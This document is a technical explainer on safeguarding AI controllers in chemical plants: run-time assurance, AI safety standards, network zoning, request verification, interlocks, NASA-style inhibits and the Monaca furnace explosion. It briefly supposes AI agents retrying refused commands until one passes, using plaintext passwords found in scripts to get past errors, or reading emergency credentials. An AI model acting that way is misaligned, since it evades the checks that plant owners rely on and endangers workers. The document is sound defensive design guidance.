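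### Reinforcement learning in a working chemical plant

The Japanese company ENEOS Materials has used an AI controller in a chemical plant at Yokkaichi since 2022. The plant purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by distillation. Operators used to adjust two valves on one purification tower about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level stable while using as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa (2022), the company that supplied the AI, says existing automatic methods could not do this.

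The AI uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, describes how the companies introduced it. They first trained it on a simulator built from plant data, and engineers reviewed its actions. For the next six months it only recommended settings, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. Then it took control of the valves.

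From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI controller ran for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. According to Yokogawa (2023), it then worked reliably for about a year while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and used 40% less steam than manual control. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. At a Yokogawa conference in 2026, ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura said it had been in use for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

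Sakura also said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited what the AI could do, and the plant's existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active. Operators could switch the AI off and return to conventional control.

This is good evidence that a learned controller can run part of a real plant for years. It is weaker evidence about the safeguards, because ENEOS and Yokogawa do not report how often the AI came close to a limit or whether an interlock ever had to stop it. Some of the interlocks were in the ordinary control system, which would limit how much risk reduction could be claimed for them under IEC 61511. The process was also forgiving enough for people to control it by adjusting it every 15 minutes, and operators were there to take over.

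Four years is also a short time for judging rare failures. Even if the AI had never given a dangerous command in that period, the record would show with 95% confidence only that it gives fewer than about 0.75 such commands a year, which is not far below the one a year in the pilot plant's calculation. Showing an accident rate below 1 in 10,000 a year from operating experience alone would take about 30,000 years without an accident.

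### Handing over to a simpler controller

A trip stops the process, so an owner would prefer to correct the AI before one occurs. Run-time assurance does this by switching to a simple, verified controller when the learned one gets close to a boundary. The best-known version is the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s for ordinary software. A similar system on the American F-16 fighter takes over from the human pilot and pulls the aircraft up when it calculates that there is almost no room left to avoid the ground.

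A Simplex system has a learned controller, a simple back-up controller and a switch that chooses between them. The switch relies on the idea of a recoverable state, meaning one from which the back-up can still keep the process within its safe limits. The switching condition is:

Leave the learned controller in charge only if every state it could reach before the next check is recoverable. Otherwise, switch to the back-up.

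Waiting until the process reaches the safe limit would be too late, since a reaction keeps giving off heat after the feed stops.

On the pilot plant, the back-up would stop the feed, turn off the heater and keep the cooling on. The state depends on the temperature, T, and the mass of unreacted B in the vessel, m, in kilograms. Each kilogram of B can warm the batch by up to 6.25 °C, or 7 °C after rounding up for safety. Without cooling, the batch could therefore reach T + 7m, which must stay below 80 °C.

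Suppose the switch checks every 30 seconds. Between checks, the original pump could add another kilogram of B, enough to raise the temperature by 7 °C, and the heater might raise it by another degree. The back-up should therefore take over when T + 7m reaches 72.

| Temperature | Unreacted B | T + 7m | Who is in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 1 kg | 67 | AI controller |
| 60 °C | 2 kg | 74 | Back-up |
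| 20 °C | 7 kg | 69 | AI controller |
| 20 °C | 8 kg | 76 | Back-up |

The last row shows the early stages of the cold-feed accident. A temperature trip would not activate at 20 °C, but this condition stops the feed with 12 kg of B still in the tank.

No ordinary instrument measures unreacted B directly, so the switch has to estimate it by comparing the amount fed with the heat that the cooling water has carried away, which takes several more sensors. The estimate also requires knowing the chemistry. If the planner replaced B with the liquid that releases three times as much heat, the 7 in the formula would have to be at least 19.

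The back-up switch should not replace the trip. If the switch runs on separate hardware from the AI and catches nine out of ten dangerous commands, demands on the trip fall to one every ten years. The chance of a burst then falls to 1 in 100,000 a year, assuming that all the layers are independent. If the switch and the AI share a computer, one fault could disable both, so the assessor should leave the switch out of the calculation.

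*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for cars, pairing an AI component that is hard to verify with a simpler monitor and a verified way of reaching a safe state. It argues that the monitor could then meet a lower safety grade than the AI's task would otherwise demand. The lower grade is justified only if the monitor can recognise the AI's dangerous errors, and a simpler device may miss some of them.

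### How the standards classify AI

The main international document on AI in protective functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It is a technical report, which means it offers information and sets no requirements. It sorts AI by how close it is to a safety function:

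| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example on the pilot plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within the safety system | A neural network decides when to trip the reactor |
| A2 | Works within the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A network checks the trip's thermometer for faults |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system; B1 allows automated decisions in the resulting function and B2 doesn't | A model helps write the trip logic |
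| C | Outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A controller changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and, through segregation and control of its behaviour, unable to affect it | A model writes production reports from a copy of the data |

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II also needs extra methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. Deep learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III. In the report's table, Class III technology has no accepted route at any level from A1 to C. At level D, existing safety methods are enough for any class.

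An AI controller that cannot write to the trip can still be at level C, though its owner may assume it is at level D. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, and the pilot plant's controller does that. To make a good case for level D, the owner would have to limit the controller's behaviour physically, with measures such as the smaller pump and the hot-vessel interlock. The report allows AI to keep learning during operation only at level D.

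ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, the first part will contain requirements and should be used together with existing safety standards, and the second will provide guidance. The third will give examples. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

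*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (October 2026) lists TS 22440 as under development. For now, a designer has to combine the 2024 report with standards, most of which don't cover AI and some of which forbid it in safety functions.

### Unforeseen limits and needless shutdowns

Critics say, with some justification, that simple protective logic responds only to limits somebody thought of in advance and that it stops the plant when nothing is wrong.

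The pilot plant's temperature trip misses the cold-feed accident, but a safeguard can work against a cause nobody foresaw, as in Kletz's gearbox story, as long as somebody has identified the dangerous condition itself. The company at the Louisville factory had not done so. An AI planner's new recipe carries the same risk, because the old trip point may be wrong for it.

Needless shutdowns cost money, tempt staff to disable the trip, and can be dangerous, since restarting has its own hazards. The usual remedy is to fit three sensors and trip only when two of them agree. If each sensor gives a false high reading once in ten years, a single-sensor trip stops the plant needlessly about once a decade. With three sensors, a second must also read falsely high before the first is repaired, which happens about once in 870 years if repairs take a week. Shared causes such as a bad calibration would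 make needless shutdowns more frequent, but three sensors still cost little compared with a lost batch.

According to the Bureau of Indian Standards document, simple limits on an AI system's output can also restrict it so much that its behaviour just copies the limiter, which removes the benefit of having the AI. An owner can accept that loss for a high-consequence step and still let the AI optimise the rest of the process.

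### Letting AI perform the protective function

Some engineers would give AI the protective function itself. One contributor to *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a mailing-list discussion from October 2025, suggests that designers may one day have to justify not using AI that would have prevented an accident. The argument is strongest where no simple sensor can detect the hazard. A thermometer can detect an overheating reactor, but it is much harder to recognise a person lying behind a dryer, or a combination of small changes that comes before a runaway reaction.

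Proving that such a system works is the main obstacle. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails on no more than 1 demand in 100, a tester needs about 300 realistic trials without a failure. That is feasible for a camera that detects people, although the trials have to include poor light, unusual clothing and odd postures. But nobody can cause 300 runaway reactions in a full-size reactor. Runaways could be simulated, though a mistake in the simulated chemistry would affect both the AI and its test. A relay that opens at 70 °C is much easier to check because it has one input and one limit.

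An AI protective function might also fail together with the AI controller. If both learned from the same plant data, neither may recognise a condition missing from that data. The Bureau of Indian Standards document allows an AI monitor but says designers have to consider how independent it is from the main system. The EU Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of some machine-learning safety components. Joint guidance from several governments' cyber agencies in December 2025 advises against using language models for safety decisions.

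The hydrogen paper describes a more cautious design. Its AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread through a confined space and shows operators the result, while an independent shutdown system with conventional logic provides the protection. The paper places the AI at level D, which seems right if the shutdown system acts entirely on its own. If operators can delay a shutdown because the display shows little gas, the AI indirectly affects the shutdown, and level C would fit better.

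AI could still do more than inform operators if it could cause a trip but not prevent one. On the pilot plant, a model that recognised early signs of a runaway could open a contact in the trip circuit, and the 70 °C limit would still work if the model missed them. The assessor would leave the model out of the calculation, so its errors could not make the estimate too optimistic. The model would cause some needless shutdowns, and the owner could remove it if they became too frequent. This arrangement suits the reactor because stopping the feed early is safe. If stopping a step halfway would make it more dangerous, the model would have to respond differently, such as by raising an alarm or moving the process to a safer stopping point.

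## Networks and the authority to give commands

A trip acts only after a bad command has disturbed the process. A well-designed network can block many such commands earlier by limiting which equipment the AI controller can reach and what it may change there.

### Levels and zones

Engineers usually draw an industrial network as a stack of levels called the Purdue model, with the equipment at the bottom and the office at the top. The last column of the table below comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies, including some from five other countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

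| Level | What it contains | On the pilot plant | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Thermometers, feed pump | None of its own, but supplies training data |
| 1 | Local controllers | The reactor's control computer | Small trained models that detect anomalies |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The reactor's operator screen | Spotting early signs of equipment faults |
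| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Batch records | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Orders, email, the AI planner | Language models and agents that improve workflows |

The pilot plant's planner runs in the office network, where language models are most common, but it sends settings to the reactor's control computer at level 1. Its commands therefore pass through almost every level of the network.

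The levels describe what each computer does. For security, engineers also divide the network into zones, following the IEC 62443 series of international standards. ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *How to Define Zones and Conduits* describes a zone as a group of equipment with the same security requirements. A conduit is the controlled link between zones. ISA (2020), the American edition of one of the standards, defines it as a group of communication channels with common security requirements. The assessor has to divide the system into zones and conduits, then assess the risk and set a target security level for each.

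The pilot plant needs at least four network zones:

- Office: the planner, orders and email.
- Buffer: a server, called a broker, that passes messages between the office and the plant.
- Control: the control computers and operator screens.
- Safety: the reactor's trip and interlock, which report their status and accept no commands.

The target levels run from 1, for accidental misuse, to 4, for a skilled attacker with ample resources. This scale does not fit an AI controller well, because the AI already has a valid login. The owner also has to assess what the AI could do with its own permissions.

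*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners, says connections should start from inside the plant. The planner would leave its request with the broker, and the control zone would collect it, so the plant's firewall would not have to accept incoming connections. The NCSC also warns that an unsecured radio link inside a plant may be part of the network's edge even if it is missing from the network diagram. On the pilot plant, the wireless link to a mobile robot could be such a link.

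### From the planner to the valve

Suppose the planner sends a request to feed B at 5 kg an hour while the vessel is at 20 °C. The feed rate is within the approved range, but feeding B at that temperature is how the cold-feed accident starts.

NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries, has a recommendation called NE 178 for handling requests from outside the control system. In *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, Pakala and Diedrich (2024) describe the checks in a draft of NE 178 and a software version they built for a water tank. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* lists the same checks in the final version. Both sources concern ordinary automation. In the table, the first five checks come from NE 178 and the rest come from the pilot plant.

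| Check | Grounds for refusal | The planner's 2 a.m. request |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The sender lacks valid credentials or permission for this kind of request | Passes |
| Verification | It breaks one of the owner's rules, such as a maximum of 5 kg an hour | Passes |
| Mapping | It matches no setting on the plant | Passes |
| Acceptance | The plant isn't ready, or a required person is absent | Passes |
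| Mapping check | The specific change is unsuitable at the moment | Fails only if the owner has added a temperature condition |
| Control computer | The value is outside a fixed band, or the AI may not change it | Passes |
| Interlock | The vessel is below 55 °C | Fails |

If nobody thought of the temperature condition, only the interlock stops the feed.

In the water-tank version, the requester can ask only to open or close the inlet valve. The system refuses to close it if the water is below the midpoint between the tank's minimum and maximum levels. With limits of 2 and 10 units, for example, it would refuse below 6.

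NE 178 also rejects a whole request if any part of it is impossible. This matters on the pilot plant. If the planner asks for heat and then B while the heater is out of service, carrying out only the second part would put B into a cold vessel. The rule cannot help if the heater fails a minute after the plant accepts the request. (Checking whole sequences of requests is a separate problem, covered in the next section.)

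A language model could weaken these checks in two ways. The water-tank system turns a short text description into a valve change, which is safe enough when only two requests are permitted. But if the owner used a second language model to interpret free text, that model could misread a request before the checks applied. The planner might also send a hundred variations of a refused request until one passed. NE 178 makes this harder by reporting a request's status without revealing how the plant works inside. The owner could also block the planner after, say, five refusals until a person has reviewed them.

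These network checks work only if nothing can bypass them. Most industrial control networks operate without authentication or encryption, according to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026). On such a network, a control computer may carry out commands from any machine that can reach it.

### Four levels of authority

| Arrangement | Main advantage | What a wrong command can do |
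|---|---|---|
| Read-only advice: the AI reads plant data and suggests settings, which a person enters | A person can reject a bad suggestion | Nothing, unless someone follows it |
| One-way data export: hardware sends a copy of the data to an AI outside the plant | The AI has no route back into the plant | Nothing, unless someone follows it |
| Set points within a fixed band: the AI changes a few settings, and the control computer limits them | The plant can run overnight without approvals | Spoil a batch, or combine permitted settings dangerously |
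| Direct actuation: the AI opens valves and runs motors | Fast responses and freedom to try new procedures | Anything the hardware allows, such as pumping B at 120 kg an hour |

The AI has no authority over the equipment under either advice or export, but export is harder to undo. Under advice, a software permission limits the AI to reading the plant's data, and someone could change that permission by mistake. Export uses a data diode, a link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction, so a stolen password cannot reverse it.

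Yokogawa's *Verification of Request* describes demonstration systems that sent plant data out through a one-way data diode and returned the results to operators as guidance. One continuously assessed the condition of an acidity sensor, so staff no longer had to service it at fixed intervals. Showing such guidance on the plant's own operator screen requires a path back into the plant network. A separate display avoids this, but operators may still stop checking the advice after many good suggestions.

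A fixed band works only if the AI cannot change the limits. CISA's 2026 guide suggests setting read and write permissions for individual data points inside a controller. The pilot plant's AI could then write the target temperature and the feed rate, read the measured temperature, and have no access to the limits. These permissions alone would still let it set the target to 200 °C, so the control computer also has to reject any target outside 55 to 65 °C.

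The owner can choose different arrangements within the same plant. Direct actuation may be acceptable for weighing, which ranked last of the six steps. The heated reaction should have a fixed band. For a recipe outside the approved range, the planner should only give advice.

### The December 2025 guidance

CISA and its partners wrote their guidance on AI for owners of critical infrastructure, and following it is voluntary. It has four principles:

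1. Understand AI, including its risks, how to develop it securely and what staff need to learn about it.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task better than established technology, protect the plant's data and question suppliers about AI in their products.
3. Establish governance and assurance, with clear responsibilities and tests away from the live plant first.
4. Build in oversight and failsafe measures, so that people can detect a failing AI system and the plant can carry on without it.

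The agencies advise that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", meaning decisions about physical safety, because these models can invent plausible but false information. They don't explain how to tell a safety decision from an ordinary one, and the difference can depend on the equipment. On the pilot plant, choosing when to feed B is a safety decision if a wrong choice can burst the vessel, but not if the hot-vessel interlock ensures that a wrong choice only delays the batch.

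The agencies prefer systems that push data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access to that network. For data going to business networks, they recommend one-way transfer and storage areas that people can audit. These measures prevent the AI system from becoming a permanent way in for an attacker.

They also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. This advice is hard to follow in an unattended plant. If the planner changes a setting every 15 minutes through an eight-hour night, someone has to approve 32 changes, probably on a phone and while tired. People could instead approve a band of settings during the day and leave any change outside it until morning. This gives less oversight than checking each command, so it is suitable only where protective functions can handle the worst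 command inside the band.

The agencies want AI-enabled processes to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for when to switch. The pilot plant has nobody to take over at night, so a conventional program must be able to pick up a half-finished batch. The agencies also warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run a plant without it, which makes manual control less dependable over time.

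The guidance is expert judgement, and the agencies offer no accident record to support it. Several contributing companies, including Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, sell network security products. Still, the advice on one-way data flow and fallback is sound engineering even when no attacker is involved.

### Zero trust

Zero trust is a security approach that does not trust a user or device merely for being inside the network, and assumes that an intruder may already be there. The 2026 CISA guide, written with the Department of War, the Department of Energy and other agencies, adapts this approach to industrial control systems. The guide is mainly for American government organisations and concerns ordinary automation.

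The agencies still consider network segmentation, the division of a network into restricted parts, one of the most effective controls. But they warn that people can connect a supposedly isolated network to other networks, misconfigure its divisions or allow too many exceptions. They recommend treating segmentation as a policy to enforce and check continuously, and separating control systems from safety systems.

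Separation at the wrong moment can also cause an accident. CISA and its co-authors warn that abruptly isolating a control system may disrupt the process and create a danger, so their guide advises making each segment as self-sufficient as possible. On the pilot plant, disconnecting the planner halfway through the feed is harmless only if the reactor's controller can keep the cooling running by itself.

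The checks can also block a command that would make the plant safer, for example when an expired security certificate stops the planner's request for more cooling. The reactor's controller should therefore increase the cooling without waiting for the planner, and the checks should make it easier to stop the feed than to start it.

For the same reason, the agencies insist that people have emergency access. They suggest short-lived, strictly audited "break-glass" accounts, which bypass normal restrictions in an emergency. On an AI-run plant, the passwords for these accounts should be kept in a locked box, because an AI agent might read them in a computer file.

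### One password, one zone

Separate network zones are effectively one zone if a single account can change both. A July 2025 advisory from CISA and the United States Coast Guard (CISA and USCG, 2025) describes a search for intruders at an American critical infrastructure organisation. The case did not involve AI.

Many of the organisation's workstations shared administrator accounts with identical passwords that never expired. Scripts on the machines contained these passwords in plain text. With permission, the team used a password from one script to log in to a workstation, then used the same account to connect to another. An ordinary office account could also reach the network segment that supervised physical equipment. Some gateway computers that should have controlled this access lacked the extra protection their role required.

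The team found no sign of an intruder, but the organisation had kept too few records for a full search. The missing records included the workstation logs that could have shown misuse of the shared accounts.

Sharing a password makes a leak more likely and more harmful. Suppose each of 40 workstations has a 1% chance a year of exposing its password. If each workstation has its own password, a leak opens one machine. If they all share one, the chance that it leaks is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33% a year, and a leak opens all 40.

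An AI agent could find a password stored in a script without any hacking skill. It might read the script while looking for the cause of an error, then use the account to get past the error. CISA and its partners advise logging the AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. If the AI uses a technician's account instead, the identity check cannot distinguish the AI's commands from the technician's.

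A shared engineering workstation causes the same problem even if every account has its own password. If staff use one machine to program the control computer, the broker and the trip, anyone who controls that machine can change all three. The Triton intruders used such a workstation.

A cloud service can join zones that look separate on a diagram. If the planner, the server that checks its requests and the login system all run under one cloud account, its administrator can change all three, and one outage can stop them all. The 2026 CISA guide advises against connecting the office's identity system directly to the plant's, because an intruder who steals office credentials could use them to move into the control network.

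An assessor can check for this by listing every account, machine and outside service that can change equipment in both of two zones. If anything is on the list, the assessor should treat the two as one zone. (Whether the remaining separation works in practice still needs a physical test, described later.)

### Data and speed

Strict separation usually loses little data, although some engineers object that it takes away the data and speed that make AI control worthwhile. If the pilot plant had 200 instruments, each sending a 16-byte reading every second, they would produce 3,200 bytes a second, or about 280 megabytes a day, which a one-way link can easily carry. The link's main limitation is that the AI cannot ask for a missing reading or a closer look at a suspicious one, so the plant has to send more data than the AI normally needs.

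Modern field devices produce useful data beyond what the control system needs, but using it once took enormous effort, according to the German manufacturers' association ZVEI (2021). NAMUR designed its open architecture to provide this data from existing plants through a separate channel, for uses such as monitoring instruments and optimising the process.

Checking commands also adds little delay to slow processes. If the checks take two seconds while B flows at 5 kg an hour, about 2.8 grams enter the vessel in that time, which warms the batch by less than 0.02 °C. Waiting for a person's approval takes far longer, which is the main reason to use a band. The AI controller at the ENEOS plant reportedly saved steam even though fixed rules limited it.

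The objection is stronger for fast tasks. A robot that uses a camera to catch a slipping flask cannot wait for a broker to pass on its commands. Its model could run inside the control zone with no outside connection, though someone would then have to bring in updates, perhaps on a memory stick. The 2026 CISA guide treats removable media as a significant route for attackers, so staff should verify each update's digital signature before installing it.

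A fixed band also stops the planner from trying a recipe that might double the yield. The planner can test that recipe on a gram of material in a laboratory, where direct actuation is much less dangerous, before people decide whether to allow it in the 100 kg reactor.

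## Sequences, hold points and irreversible steps

The network checks in the previous section mostly evaluate requests one at a time, so they can fail to stop the pilot plant's cold-feed accident, in which each command is acceptable by itself and only the order is wrong. The designer therefore has to control the sequence as well, starting with permissives and hold points.

The plant automatically checks permissives, the conditions for starting the next step. A hold point is a place where the sequence stops until a person or an independent instrument has examined a result. Builders use hold points before work that would cover something that needs inspection. For example, an inspector checks the steel bars before anyone pours concrete over them.

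### Permissives for the reaction

On the pilot plant, all of these conditions must be true before the feed valve for B may open:

| Condition | How the plant checks it | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The batch has stayed between 55 and 65 °C for ten minutes | The trip's own thermometer | B building up in a cold vessel |
| The stirrer is turning | A sensor on the shaft | B settling in a layer and reacting all at once |
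| Cooling water is flowing | A flow switch on the jacket's outlet | Heat building up in the batch |
| The vessel holds 20 kg of powder and 60 kg of solvent | Weight sensors under the vessel | A batch too concentrated to absorb the heat |
| No B has gone in since the vessel was last empty | A meter that the controller cannot reset | A double charge |
| The gates are locked and the last search is still valid | The gate circuit | Someone standing beside the vessel |
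| The dryer's heater is off | A changeover switch, described below | Two dangerous steps at once |

A permissive should check a result, not the command that was supposed to produce it. For example, a stirrer with a broken shaft can stand still while its motor runs. The plant should also weigh the powder before adding the solvent, and weigh again afterwards, because a total of 80 kg could be 30 kg of powder and 50 kg of solvent or some other mix.

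The ten minutes in the first row matter because a reading can reach its target before the equipment does. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a University of Michigan design for AI-run laboratories, cites an incubator manual's instruction to wait at least two hours after the display shows the right temperature.

If the temperature, stirrer or cooling check fails, it should cut power to the feed valve directly, so that the valve closes even halfway through the four-hour feed. A check made only at the start would be out of date by then.

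### A hold after the first half kilogram

Even if every condition in the table were true, B could still build up, for instance because the robot had weighed out the wrong powder. The simplest way to find out whether the reaction works is to try a small amount first.

The plant feeds 0.5 kg of B over six minutes, then stops the feed. If B is reacting, it releases 500 kJ, enough to warm the batch by about 3 °C or to show up as extra heat in the cooling water. If that heat hasn't appeared after another 15 minutes, the feed stays shut until a person finds out why. The vessel then contains 0.5 kg of unreacted B instead of the full 20 kg. The hold adds about 15 minutes to a four-hour feed.

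A hold point works only if its measurement can distinguish the intended result from a failure. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound, so the mass spectrometer could not tell them apart. The system classified the synthesis as successful, continued with the next steps and produced a complex mixture. Nobody was hurt. Repeating the mass measurement would have given the same wrong result, so the remedy was a second instrument that distinguishes molecules by their structure.

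### Permissives for drying

The main condition for starting the dryer's heater is that the dryer contains too little oxygen for a fire. Many solvent vapours cannot burn in nitrogen once the oxygen falls below about 10%, so the plant might require at most 4%.

Suppose the dryer holds one cubic metre of gas and receives ten cubic metres of nitrogen an hour. If the gases mix well, the oxygen falls from 21% to 4% after about 1.7 changes of gas (ln(21/4)), which takes ten minutes. The permissive should still use an oxygen meter rather than a ten-minute timer, because the timer would keep running if the nitrogen supply were empty.

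The heater also needs these conditions:

- Nitrogen is flowing, and the outlet leads to the condenser, not the room.
- The condenser is cold enough to collect the vapour.
- The dryer contains no more than 35 kg of wet powder.
- The gates are locked and the search is valid.
- The feed valve for B is shut, and less than 1 kg of unreacted B remains in the reactor.

A hold point belongs at the end of drying. The packing machine can fill a drum, but the drum should stay on site until a test shows that the powder is dry, because damp powder is easy to put right only until the drum reaches the warehouse.

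### One dangerous step at a time

The last condition in each set of permissives prevents the reaction and the dryer from running together. An explosion in one could break the other's cooling or nitrogen pipes. They may also draw on the same supplies, so a chiller that can handle either alone may not handle both at once.

The rule reduces production. If each batch occupies the reactor for five hours and the dryer for three, overlapping them yields a batch every five hours, or nearly five a day, while running them one after the other yields three a day. The owner could raise this to four by applying the rule only to the four-hour feed and the first two hours of drying, when most of the solvent comes off.

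A scheduler that maximises output tends to overlap steps wherever it can, so equipment should enforce the rule. A changeover switch can send power to the feed pump or to the dryer's heater, but not to both at the same time. The switch controls only power, and a reactor may still contain B just after its pump stops, so the dryer must also wait until less than 1 kg of unreacted B remains.

### Arming, executing and repeating

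For very dangerous actions, such as firing an explosive charge, designers often require one command to arm the equipment and another to execute the action. Arming does nothing visible and lapses after a short time, perhaps a minute. A stray or duplicated execute command has no effect if the equipment isn't armed.

Requiring separate commands to arm and start equipment protects against accidental commands but does little against a mistaken plan. An AI controller can write a script that arms a feed pump and starts it a tenth of a second later. The two steps are truly separate only if the arming command comes from a source the AI cannot control, such as a technician's key or the safety system.

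Commands can also go wrong when a message gets lost. Yang and colleagues note that after a communication timeout, a script may be unable to determine whether an instrument carried out a command fully, partly or not at all. If the planner sends a command to add 5 kg of B, receives no reply and sends it again, the reactor may get 10 kg. The command "bring the total to 5 kg" is safer, because sending it twice still gives 5 kg. Programmers call such commands idempotent, and every irreversible step should use them where possible.

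### NASA's inhibits

NASA has a stricter version of the same idea for functions that must not happen by accident, such as firing a thruster near astronauts. An inhibit is a physical break between an energy source and the function it would drive, such as a relay between a battery and an explosive charge. NASA's safety rules for Space Shuttle payloads set the number of inhibits according to the harm:

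| Worst outcome | Independent inhibits | Failures or errors the design must survive |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: an injury that doesn't disable anyone, or damage to equipment | 2 | Any one |
| Catastrophic: a death, a disabling injury or loss of the spacecraft | 3 | Any two |

Where the outcome could be catastrophic, the crew or ground staff also had to be able to monitor at least two of the three inhibits. A device that only operates an inhibit did not count as another inhibit. Three software checks in front of a single relay are therefore still one inhibit, because the relay could fail closed regardless of the software's output.

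NASA's rules for computers on the International Space Station also require each inhibit to have its own control path and a unique command. Otherwise, a fault in a shared output card or a single corrupted message could remove all the inhibits together.

One software routine that removes all three inhibits has the same weakness, even if it sends three separate commands. Suppose each inhibit has a 1 in 1,000 chance per batch of being removed by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, all three are removed in 1 batch in a billion. If a single routine removes all three and runs by mistake in 1 batch in 1,000, the three give almost no more protection than one. NASA's general software rules therefore forbid any single software event or action from starting an identified hazard. They also require software to reject out-of-sequence commands when the wrong order could cause harm.

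These rules are for ordinary software, but the danger is more likely when an AI agent writes its own code. Programmers like to combine several commands into one function, and an agent may well do the same to save steps. At least one of the inhibits should therefore be outside the agent's authority.

NASA's standard requires three inhibits on the pilot plant's feed of B, because a burst reactor could kill someone. The control computer could operate the pump's power switch, the safety system could operate the spring-closed feed valve, and a technician could open a third valve by hand. If the technician leaves that valve open so that several batches can run overnight, only two inhibits remain between batches.

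Inhibits protect against a step that starts when it shouldn't. Once the plant has removed all three for a normal batch, only the permissives and the trip still protect the reaction.

### The furnace explosion at Monaca

An accident at a Shell plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, involved two isolation valves, a single operator's screen and many written rules. The automation was ordinary, and a person gave the command.

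The plant heats ethane in seven furnaces to make ethylene. This also produces coke, a solid carbon residue that collects in a large vertical pipe called a coke trap. The hot product, cracked gas, is flammable and flows to a quench tower. Shell had not cleaned the coke traps since the plant opened in 2022. In 2025, it decided that the traps on all seven furnaces needed cleaning.

*Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) describes the findings of the CSB's final report, published on 16 September 2026. According to this account, Shell had isolated Furnace 5 by closing two motor-operated valves in series between the furnace and the quench tower. Either valve could keep the gas out while shut.

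On 4 June 2025, with the trap clean, Shell was bringing Furnace 5 back into operation and gave the valve work to a process control engineer who had never done this task. During the start-up sequence, the engineer opened a valve by mistake, which left both isolation valves open. Four other furnaces were still making cracked gas, and some of it flowed backwards from the tower into Furnace 5.

Six minutes after the mistaken command, the gas reached the furnace's lit pilot flames and exploded, rupturing a wall of the firebox, the chamber where the burners are. CSB's *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026) and the *Emergency Response Incident Report* from PA DEP, the state's environmental agency, both put the explosion at about 2:19 p.m.

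The fire forced 15 employees to leave the area. Chemical Processing reports that none of the company's employees died or suffered a serious injury. Shell estimated that the accident released about 5,100 pounds of ethylene and combustion products and caused $95 million in property damage. The furnace was out of service for seven months.

### Eleven rules and an unused control panel

Shell had foreseen this accident in its hazard analyses, which identified cracked gas flowing back through an open isolation valve during coke removal as a potentially fatal explosion hazard. The company relied on eleven controls to prevent it, all of them administrative.

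An engineer who was new to the job and did not fully understand the process could fail to apply several of the eleven safeguards for the same reason. This made the safeguards more likely to fail together than if they had been independent. If eleven independent safeguards each failed one time in ten, all of them would fail together once in 100 billion occasions.

Selas Linde North America, which licensed the furnace technology, had provided engineered controls against backflow that worked through a panel near the furnace. These controls safeguarded the furnace in other situations, but Shell had not set up the panel for use while workers were removing the double isolation.

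The screen made the mistake easier. It showed three nearly identical valves in a single logic diagram, and their tags differed only in the last digit. Opening one required no confirmation.

The screen also belonged to the furnace's safety instrumented system, so the mistaken command to open the valves during start-up came through the system that should have been able to block it. Two valves would be one short of the three barriers NASA requires for a hazard that could kill. The valves also lacked separate command paths, since one person could open both from one screen.

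The CSB recommended that Shell install and maintain an engineered control to prevent backflow in every mode of furnace operation. It also told the company to search the unit's hazard analysis for other deviations that only administrative controls address. Where one of these could kill or seriously injure someone, or cause substantial property damage, Shell should adopt an inherently safer design or an engineered control.

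An assessor can make the same search at any plant by taking each high-consequence step, crossing out every safeguard that is only a rule, and repeating this for start-up, cleaning and maintenance. The 36 entries for the pilot plant already include these modes.

### If an AI had sent the command

The gas would have behaved the same way if an AI controller had sent the commands. Both valves would have responded, the pilots would have been lit, and nothing in the equipment would have prevented the sequence. The eleven rules would still have been administrative controls if they had been copied into the AI controller's instructions. A working interlock against backflow would have stopped the sequence regardless of who or what sent the commands.

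An AI might have been less likely to choose the wrong valve, because software that sends commands by tag name doesn't confuse two similar symbols on a screen. But a language model can still pick the wrong one of three tags that differ by a digit, and an agent that reads the operator's screen would face the same poor labels. If the procedure contained the wrong tag, the AI might copy it.

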